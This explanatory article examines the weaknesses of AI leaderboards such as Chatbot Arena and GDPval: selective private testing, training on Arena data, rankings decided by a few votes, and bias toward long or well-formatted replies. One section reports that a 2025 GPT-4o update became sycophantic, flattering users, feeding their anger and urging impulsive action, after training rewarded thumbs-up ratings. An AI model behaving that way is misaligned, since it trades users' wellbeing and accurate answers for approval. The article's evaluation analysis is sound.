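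A higher standard isn't necessarily a mistake to correct. If people now rely on chatbots for harder work, a reply that was good enough in 2023 may no longer meet their needs. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the current verdicts alongside the corrected ones.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Singh and colleagues also object to private testing. Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model without publishing every score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that submits its own models to Arena.

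Even if all 27 versions had been identical, their scores would have differed by chance. With 1,200 votes each against equally strong opponents, each score would have a standard error of about 10 Elo points, and the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

In its reply, Arena argued that such errors soon disappear because it keeps collecting votes. In the example, another 1,200 votes for the chosen version would halve the error in its combined score, and 10,800 would reduce it to about 2 points. Arena put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It said the gain of about 100 points in Singh and colleagues' simulation resulted from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

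Singh and colleagues tried the method on Arena itself. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so chance could explain the gaps. Arena uses the overlap to argue that identical models don't get meaningfully different scores. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance until enough new votes arrive.

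If a version scores higher because Arena's voters really do prefer it, fresh votes don't remove its advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit of testing, because it helps developers find their best models. The programmer Simon Willison objects that unpublished scores encourage developers to game the ranking and hide how well their other attempts did. Arena promised to let every developer test several versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

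The version that wins comparisons may also differ from the one people can use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the first Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version separately.

### Training on the leaderboard's own prompts

Developers can also train their models on data from Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that this could fit models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of Arena's data, while 83 models with published weights had together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data from Arena.

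| Share of data from Arena | Win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard uses a language model to judge responses to 500 difficult prompts from Arena. Arena correctly objects that the experiment used no human votes, so it doesn't show how much a model's Arena score would rise. But the win rate more than doubled while the score on the MMLU knowledge test fell slightly. The model may have improved in ways that MMLU doesn't measure, but the higher win rate can't show that its knowledge improved.

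### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then recalculated the scores without them.

| Comparisons | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
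|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared tasks) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two leading models were versions of GPT-4, and the two decisive votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected losses like these have the largest effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model's score implies a 90% chance of beating an opponent, one loss to that opponent lowers the score as much as nine wins raise it.

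Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully chosen tasks. However, MT-bench also includes only six models, and their scores may be further apart. The same study found that rankings are easier to reverse when scores are close, whoever the judges are.

Removing the two most influential votes can swap the ranks of two nearly equal versions of GPT-4, which is a good reason to ignore tiny differences at the top of a leaderboard. It is much weaker evidence against improvement over several years, because removing those votes couldn't erase the 245-point rise that Chen and colleagues measured. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious risk. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred false votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

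### Style and length

Voters may prefer a reply because of how it looks. In 2024 LMSYS added style to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate this effect:

log-odds of A beating B = s_A − s_B + Σ β_k × (difference in style feature k).

The features are length and the use of headings, lists and bold type. Each β_k measures how much one of them affects the vote, and length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, a small model that had done surprisingly well on Arena, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

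Suppose two models are equally good, but A's longer replies add 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. A then wins 56% of the time, and the unadjusted ranking puts it 43 Elo points ahead. Adjusting for length removes this lead. It can also remove too much, since a reply may be longer because it includes evidence the voter wanted. And it can't correct for qualities nobody has measured, such as flattery or false confidence.

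Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in human evaluation, says that it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes and that voters choose impressive formatting over correct answers. The figure is hard to interpret because Arena has four voting options and careful judges also disagree with one another. Whatever the exact figure, someone who doesn't check the facts in two replies can only judge how reliable they seem.

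### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which compared the responses of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

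OpenAI attributed part of the problem to a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It concluded that this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each rating concerns a single reply, so these ratings are not pairwise comparisons. The A/B tests did compare the two versions, however, and the results favoured the one that OpenAI had to withdraw.

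OpenAI reported that, besides praising users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. A user can enjoy such a reply and still be worse off for it. The A/B tests may have accurately measured what users liked over a short period, but the testers were judging how the model should behave. In ordinary overoptimization, people who judge the new replies can reveal that training has made the replies worse, but here users' responses wrongly suggested an improvement.

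### Comparing AI with professionals

Arena's scores compare AI models only with one another, while GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares their work with people's. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering plan, and completed each one themselves. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

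The table gives results that OpenAI reported for successive models.

| Model | Date reported | AI's work at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |

The saved human work works like a frozen reference because it doesn't change when developers release new models. Results measured against it are also easier to understand than Elo scores. However, the tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the results don't show whether an AI system could do a whole job, which also involves finding out what needs doing.

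These percentages count ties along with the AI's wins, so 50% doesn't mean the two sides are equal. If experts call two pieces of work equally good in 20% of cases and favour each side equally often in the rest, the AI's figure is 60%. Publishing wins and ties separately would avoid this confusion.

Comparing an AI with a professional becomes less informative as the AI's win rate approaches 100%. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that system X beats the professional 95% of the time and system Y 98%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, Y would beat X in 72% of direct comparisons, a lead of about 165 Elo points. But with one comparison for each of the 220 public tasks, the three-point difference in their win rates against the professional could easily be chance. The same number of direct comparisons between X and Y would show a clear lead for Y.

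Expert errors also limit how high a system can score. If one expert in ten chose at random, a system whose work was always better than the professional's would win only 95% of the time, no matter how much more it improved.

A developer could then use a harder human standard, such as work by a team with more time, or compare AI systems directly with each other. Direct comparisons would again separate the best systems, but they wouldn't show how much better any of them was than a professional. To estimate that, the developer could include an older system whose record against people is known. If the experts could no longer judge which work was better, this would be of little use, and the developer would need outside checks, such as whether an engineering plan works when someone builds it.
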